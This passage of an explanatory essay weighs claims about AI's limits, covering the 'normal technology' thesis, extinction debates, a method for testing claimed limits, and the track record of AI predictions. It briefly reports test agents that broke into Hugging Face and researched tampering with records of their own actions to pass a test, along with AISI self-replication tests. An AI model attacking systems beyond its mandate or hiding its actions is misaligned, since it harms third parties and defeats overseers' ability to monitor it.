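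Even a modest acceleration matters if safety testing cannot keep up. A team of four spent more than a year preparing and running the biology trial, and the models it tested were out of date by the time the results appeared.

### AI as a normal technology

The strongest remaining case for limits on danger does not depend on AI lacking any particular ability. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society through people and institutions, and rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species. The essay is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation about how governments and companies should treat AI.

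*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* summarises the thesis as a long causal chain between what AI can do and how it affects society. Slides for a talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, break the chain into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the LLM. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Some people adopt those products early, and working habits and institutions adapt later. Each stage takes time, and a model's high test score does not guarantee that the product will be useful.

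Many of these delays would remain even if the AI were far more intelligent. A hospital testing a treatment has to wait to see whether patients recover. A bank that lets a machine make its lending decisions is still liable for the mistakes, so it will want evidence from small trials first.

The thesis also separates capability from power. Kapoor argued in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that present systems are not on track to reach general intelligence, and that even capable systems cannot wield power until people and institutions make choices that allow it. The second point does not depend on the first, because even an AI that could run a company better than any executive could not do so until the owners appointed it.

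This is a persuasive account of why AI might take decades to transform medicine or law. It is less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because most of the delays it describes come from caution. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval and aren't liable to customers, so even an unreliable tool may be useful to them immediately.

The break-in at Hugging Face is also awkward for the thesis because Narayanan and Kapoor say that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, but OpenAI was still testing these agents internally. No customer had adopted them, and no institution had decided to give them power over Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had also made choices, by running so many agents at once and failing to isolate them, and that this was an ordinary kind of failure for which better security is an ordinary remedy. That reply is fair, but it makes safety depend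 on companies choosing well before anything goes wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Defenders have so far coped with a doubling in the number of software flaws, which supports this approach. Biology is a harder case because a company can send a software fix to millions of computers within a day, but developing, testing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer.

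### Extinction

LeCun dismisses the worst outcomes more firmly than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports that he considers fears of human extinction from AI wrong and "extremely destructive", and that he blames those fears for depression among some teenagers. On jobs, he told Fortune (2026) that there is "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions.

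Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, disagrees. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports his warning that within ten years, machines far more intelligent than people and with "preservation goals" of their own could drive humanity extinct. Bengio's warning is about machines that do not exist yet, so it could be correct even if no present system poses that risk.

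LeCun is probably right about present systems, but there is a more direct reason to think so than his technical case that LLMs lack a world model. An AI trying to escape human control would have to keep itself running while people tried to shut it down. AISI tested models on simplified versions of the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. The success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent in the summer of 2025, but the models struggled to set up copies on new computers and keep access to them. AISI judged at the time that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were more capable than the ones in those tests, yet activity on their message board had largely died down within a week, after many of their runs ended.

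Those agents do count against one common reason for dismissing the risk, that machines have no desires and so no motive to resist people. They attacked a company and researched ways to tamper with the records of their actions because they were trying to pass a test, and they needed no wish for power or survival to do so.

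## How to test a claimed limit

New claims about what AI cannot do appear all the time, and a reader can check most of them in five steps.

### Step 1: Compare the theorem with the system

If a claim rests on a proof, find the exact statement that the author proved and compare it with the system people use. Four questions catch most mismatches:

- Does the theorem cover a single pass through the network, or everything the model writes?
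- Does it allow the system to run programs and look things up?
- Does it require a perfect answer in every case, or a good answer in typical cases?
- Is the task in the theorem the same as the task in the conclusion?

Sikka and Sikka's argument about agents, for example, relied on a limit that covers only a single pass.

The last question matters even when an argument contains no error. Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can fully model a human brain, but they count LLMs as partial models. In a footnote, they call LLMs very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. So even if they are right about the brain, their argument sets no clear limit on a particular skill, such as breaking into computers.

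### Step 2: See whether the argument proves too much

One way to test a claimed limit is to rerun the argument with a person in place of the machine, or with a task that machines have already mastered in place of the disputed one. If the new conclusion is false, the argument has a faulty premise or a faulty step. Guerzhoy used this method on the proof that human-like AI is intractable, pointing out that it would also rule out learning to classify ImageNet photographs.

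A common claim is that an LLM can't plan because it produces one word at a time. But people also speak one word at a time, and they can plan. A sceptic may reasonably answer that people work out what they want to say before they start. This changes the claim, because the supposed obstacle is now a lack of internal planning, and researchers can look inside a network for signs of such planning. The method rarely ends a dispute, but it often exposes a premise that somebody can test.

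### Step 3: Isolate the supposed cause

Many claimed limits rest on experiments in which models fail. To show that the models fail because they lack some ability, researchers need two versions of a task that differ only in whether the task requires that ability. The model, prompt, tools and computing budget have to stay the same.

A change in a test's set-up can easily look like a change in a model's ability. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group upgraded the software, environments and token limits for this programming test in February 2026. When it retested the same key models, their scores rose significantly.

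*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the best-known experiments on whether LLMs reason. The team, most of them at Apple, suspected that models had seen the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most models scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and lower still when the problems had more parts.

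Accuracy fell most, by up to 65 percent, when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to a problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current LLMs "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data.

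#### Could the drop be chance?

A score on 100 questions is imprecise. A model that gets 80 percent right in the long run will score between 72 and 88 on about 95 percent of such tests, so a drop of four points may be due to chance. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applied a standard significance test to the published totals. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better.

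Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models and accounted for differences in question difficulty. Eight models did significantly worse on the variants at the usual 5 percent threshold. But at that threshold, 20 tests would produce one false alarm on average even if no model really did worse. After a correction for this, only Microsoft's small model phi-2 still did significantly worse, falling from 60 to 39.7 percent.

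The other models may also have been affected. In the new results, 19 of the 20 models scored at least slightly lower on the variants, and a test based on 100 original questions can easily miss a small decline. The ICLR Blogposts analysis of the models together also found weak evidence of a general decline. These results make some decline likely, but they don't show what caused it.

#### Could something else have caused it?

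Besides being new, the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. For example, one original problem involves 62 toys, while its template allows only numbers between 100 and 500. A model that reasoned perfectly but made mistakes when adding would do worse on the variants. When Długosz and colleagues adjusted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight significant declines were no longer significant.

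They also separated reasoning from arithmetic by having the eight models write a short program for each problem and then running the programs. With the simpler version of this prompt, phi-2 solved 63 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the variants. It could evidently set up the variants about as well as the originals, so its 20-point drop probably came from arithmetic.

The original hypothesis could still be right for some models. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral did significantly worse on the variants only with the original prompt, and larger numbers did not explain the decline. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that these two models repeated patterns from their training data. All 20 models were small and open, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

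#### Were the irrelevant remarks irrelevant?

Chance does not explain the kiwi results, since ICLR Blogposts found that all 25 models did significantly worse when the problems contained such remarks. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) explores another explanation, that many of the remarks could reasonably affect the answer. Apple had not released its questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write similar remarks for 945 problems. GPT-4o and two newer Claude models lost about as much accuracy as models had in the original experiment.

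The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge the remarks, and it classed only 117 as irrelevant. For instance, it rejected a remark that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three. On the remaining 117 problems, the models' accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. GPT-4o had also been tested in Apple's experiment, so newer models alone don't explain the difference.

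This objection is good but not conclusive. A remark that GPT-5.5 easily ignores may be easy for any model to ignore, in which case the filter removed the difficult questions along with the unclear ones. Also, a small kiwi is still a kiwi, so ambiguity hardly excuses o1-mini's answer.

The experiments include no comparison with people. Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild who understood mathematics, but they reported no tests of schoolchildren. If children also subtracted the small kiwis, the mistake would not show that models lack something people have.

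#### Does the conclusion fit every model?

Even a well-controlled experiment can lead to an overly broad conclusion. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, asked four models to solve simple additions written in a code where words stood for digits and signs. In one prompt, "what is the capital of France , answer in one word" stood for 34825 + 6071 =. The experiment kept the sums the same and changed only the meaning of the words.

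GPT-4o solved 94 percent of the sums when the code consisted of meaningless strings, but only 40 percent when it spelled out questions like this one, so the misleading words clearly caused the errors. But o1 solved every sum at every level except the most misleading, where it solved 94 percent. De Leeuw and colleagues still concluded that LLMs have no genuine capacity to reason, but the best model's result matters more than the average for a claim about all LLMs.

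### Step 4: Check the measure itself

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and has to fix the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. By early 2026, progress seemed to be levelling off, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the models or the benchmark were to blame. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these, or 82 problems:

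- In 49 problems, the tests were too narrow and could reject correct repairs. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26 problems, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single fault, while the tests also checked repairs to two others.
- The other seven problems had various flaws.

These 82 problems make up about 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from their descriptions, a perfect programmer who couldn't guess the hidden requirements would score about 84 percent. So the apparent ceiling may have come largely from the test.

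OpenAI also found contamination, which instead inflates scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter missing from the description, and the model's chain of thought included memorized information about which software version had introduced it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

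Landgrebe and Smith cite this audit as evidence that high scores do not prove ability. They are right about contamination. But the flawed tests, which they also cite, mostly rejected correct work, so this part of the audit suggests that models were better than their scores. The audit can't show which effect was larger, because OpenAI reviewed only problems that o3 often failed. We would expect to find overly strict tests among those problems, while tests that accept bad repairs would mostly be among the problems that models passed.

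Other faults push scores in a known direction. The unsolvable river-crossing puzzles in Apple's experiment made models look worse than they were. Landgrebe and Smith point to research showing that AI graders favour longer answers, which raises wordy models' scores. They also describe how some companies privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best result. Such selection can raise scores substantially. If ten variants each had an 80 percent chance of getting any question right, the best score on a 100-question test would average about 86 by luck alone.

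The most useful check is to read a sample of the answers marked wrong and a sample of those marked right, which takes patience but little expertise. The next step is to look for results on private questions, or on questions written after the model's training ended.

### Step 5: Turn the claim into a dated question

The claim "LLMs will never really understand" is too vague to test. A testable version has to specify the kind of system, the task, the tools and budget allowed, the score that counts as success, the deadline and who judges the result. It should also include a rule for what happens if the test is faulty.

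Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, set out a bet that does much of this. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects rapid progress. If AI systems can perform at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If they can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide. The bet has over a year to go.

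The tasks differ greatly in how easy they are to judge. One is to convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can verify. Three others are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, and the judges may find it hard to agree on what counts. Brundage needs AI to succeed at one or more of these three, because he loses if it fails more than two tasks.

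The stakes show how confident Brundage was. He risks $20,000 to win $2,000, which is a fair bet only if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91 percent. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* were much less optimistic, giving him a 17 percent chance in early 2025, when 54 people had taken part.

A Brier score measures how good such forecasts were once the result is known. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

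Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. For this bet, the possible scores are:

| Forecast that Brundage wins | Score if he wins | Score if he loses |
|---|---|---|
| 91% (implied by the stakes) | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 17% (Metaculus) | 0.69 | 0.03 |

The score rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 17 percent expects a score of 0.14 from saying so, and a worse 0.17 from saying it is zero. One result proves little, because events with a 17 percent chance happen about one time in six. A fair comparison between a sceptic and an optimist needs their average scores over many questions.

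A bet can also rely on official statistics instead of a panel of judges. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen stake $60,000 that US real GDP per person will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho stake $240,000 that it won't. This should be much easier to settle than a dispute about Oscar-calibre screenplays, but growth is a less direct measure of AI's abilities, because AI could match human experts without making the economy grow that fast.

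A bet with a deadline is a good way to test a claim that something will not happen *soon*. Someone who claims that it can never happen could lose such a bet, but winning wouldn't prove them right. The best question to ask them is what result within the next few years would change their mind.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Hassabis had proposed a test of whether AI can make a great discovery. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. If they kept later knowledge out, the system could not have memorised the answer.

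Much of the necessary material existed by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. The result would also be easy to check, because a correct theory has to account for Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century and predict that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the figure Einstein calculated in 1911.

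Keeping later knowledge out is hard. A scanned book from 1905 may come with a preface from 1950, and a researcher who knows the theory may unintentionally give hints. Much less text is also available for training. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built a family of historical models, Ranke-4B, including one trained on no text from after 1913. These models have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, about 1/250 of LeCun's figure for a typical modern training set. A model of that size would probably fail at advanced physics even if LLMs can make discoveries.

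If a system derived the theory without hints or leaks, it would be very hard to maintain that LLMs can only repeat what people have already worked out. A failure would be much weaker evidence in the other direction, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

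## The record of past predictions

For about 70 years, people have been predicting what AI will and won't do, and many of the deadlines have passed. Later writers often misquote these predictions, so the original wording matters.

### Chess

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a digital computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the evidence behind his confidence. One computer was already designing electric motors for a manufacturer, another played fair checkers, and a third composed music. But by 1967 no computer had become world chess champion or proved an important new theorem.

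The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized these predictions before their deadline had passed. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and reported that a program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. He is often misremembered as saying that a computer would never play good chess, or never beat a child. In 1967 he played a new program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT and lost badly. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, recounts that when a newsletter printed the game beside the sentence about amateur chess, Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction.

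That was true of the sentence, but he did make predictions in the paper. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle two of them. Of the other two, he called the area that included chess and proofs in advanced mathematics "amenable to only a small extent" and the one that included translating ordinary language "totally intractable". He argued that significant progress in these two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

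Papert objected that Dreyfus never said what would count as significant, so nobody could tell whether Greenblatt's program refuted him. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s, without considering what a machine a million times more powerful could do. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so there are about 30⁶, or 729 million, possible sequences of six moves. Deep Blue, a digital computer built by IBM, could examine about 200 million positions per second, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

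Dreyfus was therefore right about Simon's dates and wrong about the limit. *AI prediction case study 2* similarly credits him with understanding why ambiguity was hard for computers but faults him for taking his predictions to extremes. He had quoted Claude Shannon's idea of a computer that worked with patterns and vague similarities, and he could say in his defence that neural networks resemble the machine he hoped for. But he also insisted that such a machine could not be a digital computer, and today's neural networks run on digital chips.

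Douglas Hofstadter made a different mistake about chess in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He speculated that a program could beat everyone at chess only if it had general intelligence, in which case it might say it was bored and prefer to talk about poetry. He presented this as a personal opinion that might change. The computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that he found the idea far-fetched even in 1979. Deep Blue refuted it by winning without general intelligence.

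### Perceptrons and the Lighthill report

In 1969 Papert and Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of simple neural networks. People often say that it proved that neural networks cannot compute "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The limit applies only to a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results and answers yes if the total is above a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive or, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

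w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t,  t ≥ 0

The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, this sum is also more than *t*, which contradicts the third. A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and the output unit returns 1 if only the first is active.

Minsky and Papert's own theorems covered harder problems, such as telling whether a drawn figure is all in one piece, but they too were about networks with one adjustable layer. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject this. The judgement was wrong, since every LLM is a network with many layers. It also seems inconsistent with Papert's complaint, a year earlier, that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof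 that a problem was unsolvable. Marcus recounts in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022) that enthusiasm for neural networks cooled for over a decade after Minsky and Papert's book came out.

The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the British government's research council in 1973. He found that the field had not had the impact its founders promised, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in possibilities that a program has to search. This was a fair account of the methods of the time. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. In a television debate that year, Lighthill also argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. After 53 years, no robot on sale can do whatever housework its owner asks for.

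### Questions that language models got wrong

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 in 2020 by giving it short stories to continue. In one, someone pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and is very thirsty. GPT-3 continued with "drink it. You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that it could not reason about the most basic everyday events.

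In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tested newer models on some of Marcus's published examples and found that they avoided many of the errors. He bet that larger models would keep eliminating such mistakes. Marcus replied that developers might have fixed the particular questions he had published, so the same kind of error would return if the questions were reworded. That is a fair point, but an error that a later version of the same kind of model avoids still isn't evidence of a lasting limit on that kind of model.

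LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022 that a model trained on text, even one as powerful as a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He believed that no text in the world explains this. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves.

Models may have learned the answer from the interview, which explains the example, or from discussions of LeCun's mistake. But chatbots also handled many variations that people could easily make up, such as a cup on a moving tray. LeCun had underestimated how much physics people write down in passing. His broader claim, that a robot needs more than text to learn how to act, doesn't depend on this example.

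### Marcus's wall

In 2018, Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that the technique "may well be approaching a wall", and he traced the warning back to 2012. His 2022 essay is more cautious than its title, suggesting that developers may already be running into limits to scaling, "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

It also argues that AI needs symbols. Its best evidence was a contest at the end of 2021 in the computer game NetHack, where the dungeon is different every time. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

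In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) graded about 20 passages of the essay. He marked most "still true", the rest open or pending, and none wrong. The table compares his verdicts on the main claims with how things stand now.

| Claim in the 2022 essay | Marcus's verdict, March 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever | Still true | True, but not a forecast |
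| Better word prediction is not deep comprehension | Still true | Too vague to score |
| Deep-learning systems often make stupid errors | Still true | Errors continue, but many of the examples are out of date |
| Machines that read legal documents and give medical advice may not be a few years away | Pending; no reliable versions | Wide use for both, though still with errors |
| Scaling may not produce safe self-driving cars | Pending; no commercial rollout | Driverless taxis in some cities, but no car that can drive anywhere |
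| Combining neural networks with symbols is the best way forward | Pending | Depends on what counts as a combination |
| Machines are nowhere near a robot housekeeper | Still true | Still true |

Most of these passages describe the state of AI in 2022, which is one reason the marks were so good. A description can stay true for two years without showing that anything prevents progress. The verdict on cars was also too harsh, because Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020.

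Marcus said he was grading only some of what he had written, but he left out the sentence about diminishing returns, which comes closest to the claim in the essay's title. A commenter on Marcus's blog pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-4, a significant advance, only a year after the essay. In early 2025 Marcus conceded that there had been one more huge advance and that he had not foreseen how well OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports, would work. He thought the essay was otherwise "bang on", because adding data and computing power had since brought disappointing results.

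He had a good case at that moment, because pretraining had stalled and developers had needed a new method, as he had said they would. But developers restored progress by training networks to reason at length, not by using the symbolic rules he had recommended, and pretraining produced large gains again in 2026. The essay holds up best as a warning that no single method would be enough, but its forecast that deep learning was about to stall was wrong.

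### Mathematics

Predictions about machine mathematics leave little room to argue about the outcome, because a proof is either correct or not. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. Machines were not doing so by then, and optimistic predictions about mathematics had a poor record for decades.

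Recent forecasts have been too pessimistic. In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a test of 12,500 competition problems. The best model solved about 7 percent, while a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics got 40 percent. Hendrycks and his colleagues warned that simply making models bigger would be an impractical way to reach high scores if the trend continued. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author, then paid professional forecasters to predict the best score in future years. They expected 12.7 percent by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022.

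The paper's warning about method held up better than the forecasts. Minerva was a very large model, but Google also trained it further on scientific text, had it write out its steps, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

Forecasters also thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 percent and experts put it at 8.6 percent. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers who worried about AI, gave about 8 percent and at least 16 percent respectively. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

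#### The proofs of 2026

At the end of 2025, it was still news when a model solved any open problem alone. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that GPT-5 surprised the mathematician Johannes Schmitt by using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which Mint's *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem* ranks among the deepest unresolved questions in mathematics.

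On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes six weeks of work in which Alpöge chose directions and Claude developed arguments that he was increasingly unable to follow. The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a proof checker. Within a day, specialists confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several independent programs checked every step.

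Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP. The question concerns two quantities that people can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a two-by-two table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

determinant = ad − bc,  permanent = ad + bc

The determinant and the permanent of a 13-by-13 table each have more than six billion terms. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) explains that mathematicians know an efficient shortcut for the determinant, while the new result rules out any comparable shortcut for the permanent. Anthropic's paper credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. Dreyfus had put proofs of this difficulty in the same area as chess, which he thought digital computers could handle only to a small extent.

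Do these proofs contain new ideas, or did AI only combine old ones faster? Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that in March, the mathematician Terence Tao said proving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis was completely different. The November results in computer science also seem to have produced general tools, since Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of them share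 a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions.

A full answer for the Riemann hypothesis will take time. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understands the proof. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, and others are still examining it. If it is correct, humans could solve the problem too, but Claude's proof would be no less original.

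#### Where AI made less progress

The search for elliptic curves of high rank is a contrasting case. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions that are fractions. In 2024 the record was a curve of rank at least 29. Epoch AI had listed rank 30 as a challenge for AI in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that a solution would require a useful new idea.

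Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank 30 and 31 in August 2026, and the record is now at least 32. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that all the new curves came from a technique Noam Elkies introduced in 2006, which involves slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, one of the searchers, estimates that he and others have examined about 10¹⁹ curves and found three of rank at least 32. He also found several new surfaces that work as well as Elkies's.

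Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three curves, had half expected a new record every week after rank 31 was reached, which would have suggested that somebody had a method for reaching any rank. He sees no hint that any person or computer has such a method. AI passed Epoch AI's test without producing the new idea that the test was meant to detect.

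This is good evidence that AI does not produce a breakthrough wherever people apply it, but weak evidence for a limit on what AI can do, because human mathematicians are stuck on the same question. *Understanding AI* raises a more important doubt about whether the ability extends far beyond mathematics and programming, since a model that solves the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

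### Optimists who were wrong

In his most famous forecast, Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985 they could do very little of it, and the field was heading into a slump.

In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposed a rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, then or in the near future, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. The rule works well for recognising faces or spoken words. But a driver needs less than a second to judge whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, and judgements like that delayed self-driving cars for years.

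In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should "stop training radiologists now", because it was completely obvious that deep learning would do better within five years. He added that it might take ten, which critics usually leave out. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, decide which scans to do and take responsibility for the result, so AI could become better at reading images without replacing radiologists.

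Carmakers have repeatedly missed their target dates for self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford promised a fully autonomous car for ride services by 2021, and Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk predicted over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. Safety depends on how cars handle rare events, so their early success on ordinary roads made driving look closer to solved than it was. In the 2022 essay, Marcus describes a Tesla that failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign, and the driver had to take over.

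### Surveys and tournaments

Individual cases can't show how accurate forecasters are in general. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of these dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whether it was made in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. The recurring gap suggests that many people used "20 years" to mean roughly "not now, but in my lifetime". It does not show that recent predictions are wrong, since a 2010 prediction of "15 to 25 years" can't be proved wrong before 2035.

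AI researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is framed. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. But for the automation of every occupation, the date in the 2023 survey was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same world, so neither date deserves much trust.

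Questions about specific tests are easier to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, four questions about AI benchmarks had been settled by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent, so both groups had expected slower progress. Superforecasters rely heavily on how often things happened in the past, which works badly when a trend suddenly steepens. On the Olympiad question, they gave the actual outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, for a Brier score of 0.95, far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50 percent.

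### Selection and changed criteria

Famous predictions are a biased sample because failed predictions attract more attention than cautious forecasts that came true. The website AGIRecord collects optimistic forecasts that failed, and fans of AI share LeCun's remark about the table because it failed too. Suppose 1,000 people each make one prediction with 90 percent confidence, and that confidence is exactly right. About 100 of the predictions will still fail, and a website that lists only those failures would make the whole group look foolish.

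Forecasters on both sides have also adjusted their claims afterwards. Hinton recast his forecast about radiologists as one about reading images. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Marcus said his 2022 essay was about why scaling wouldn't produce AGI, which is easier to defend than the suggestion that returns were already diminishing. He also counted the later price war between AI companies as vindicating the essay, although he did not explicitly predict one until 2023.

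Optimists have sometimes counted weak results as successes. Dreyfus describes how the scientist W. Ross Ashby praised Gelernter's program for finding a proof about isosceles triangles that Ashby said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Pappus of Alexandria had in fact published the proof in about AD 300. The philosopher Michael Scriven said in 1959 that machines could already play "a good game" of chess, a year before one lost to a ten-year-old.

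Changing one's mind can be an honest response to evidence. Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He gave up the claim that the evidence had refuted, that chess requires thought, and kept his idea of what thought is.

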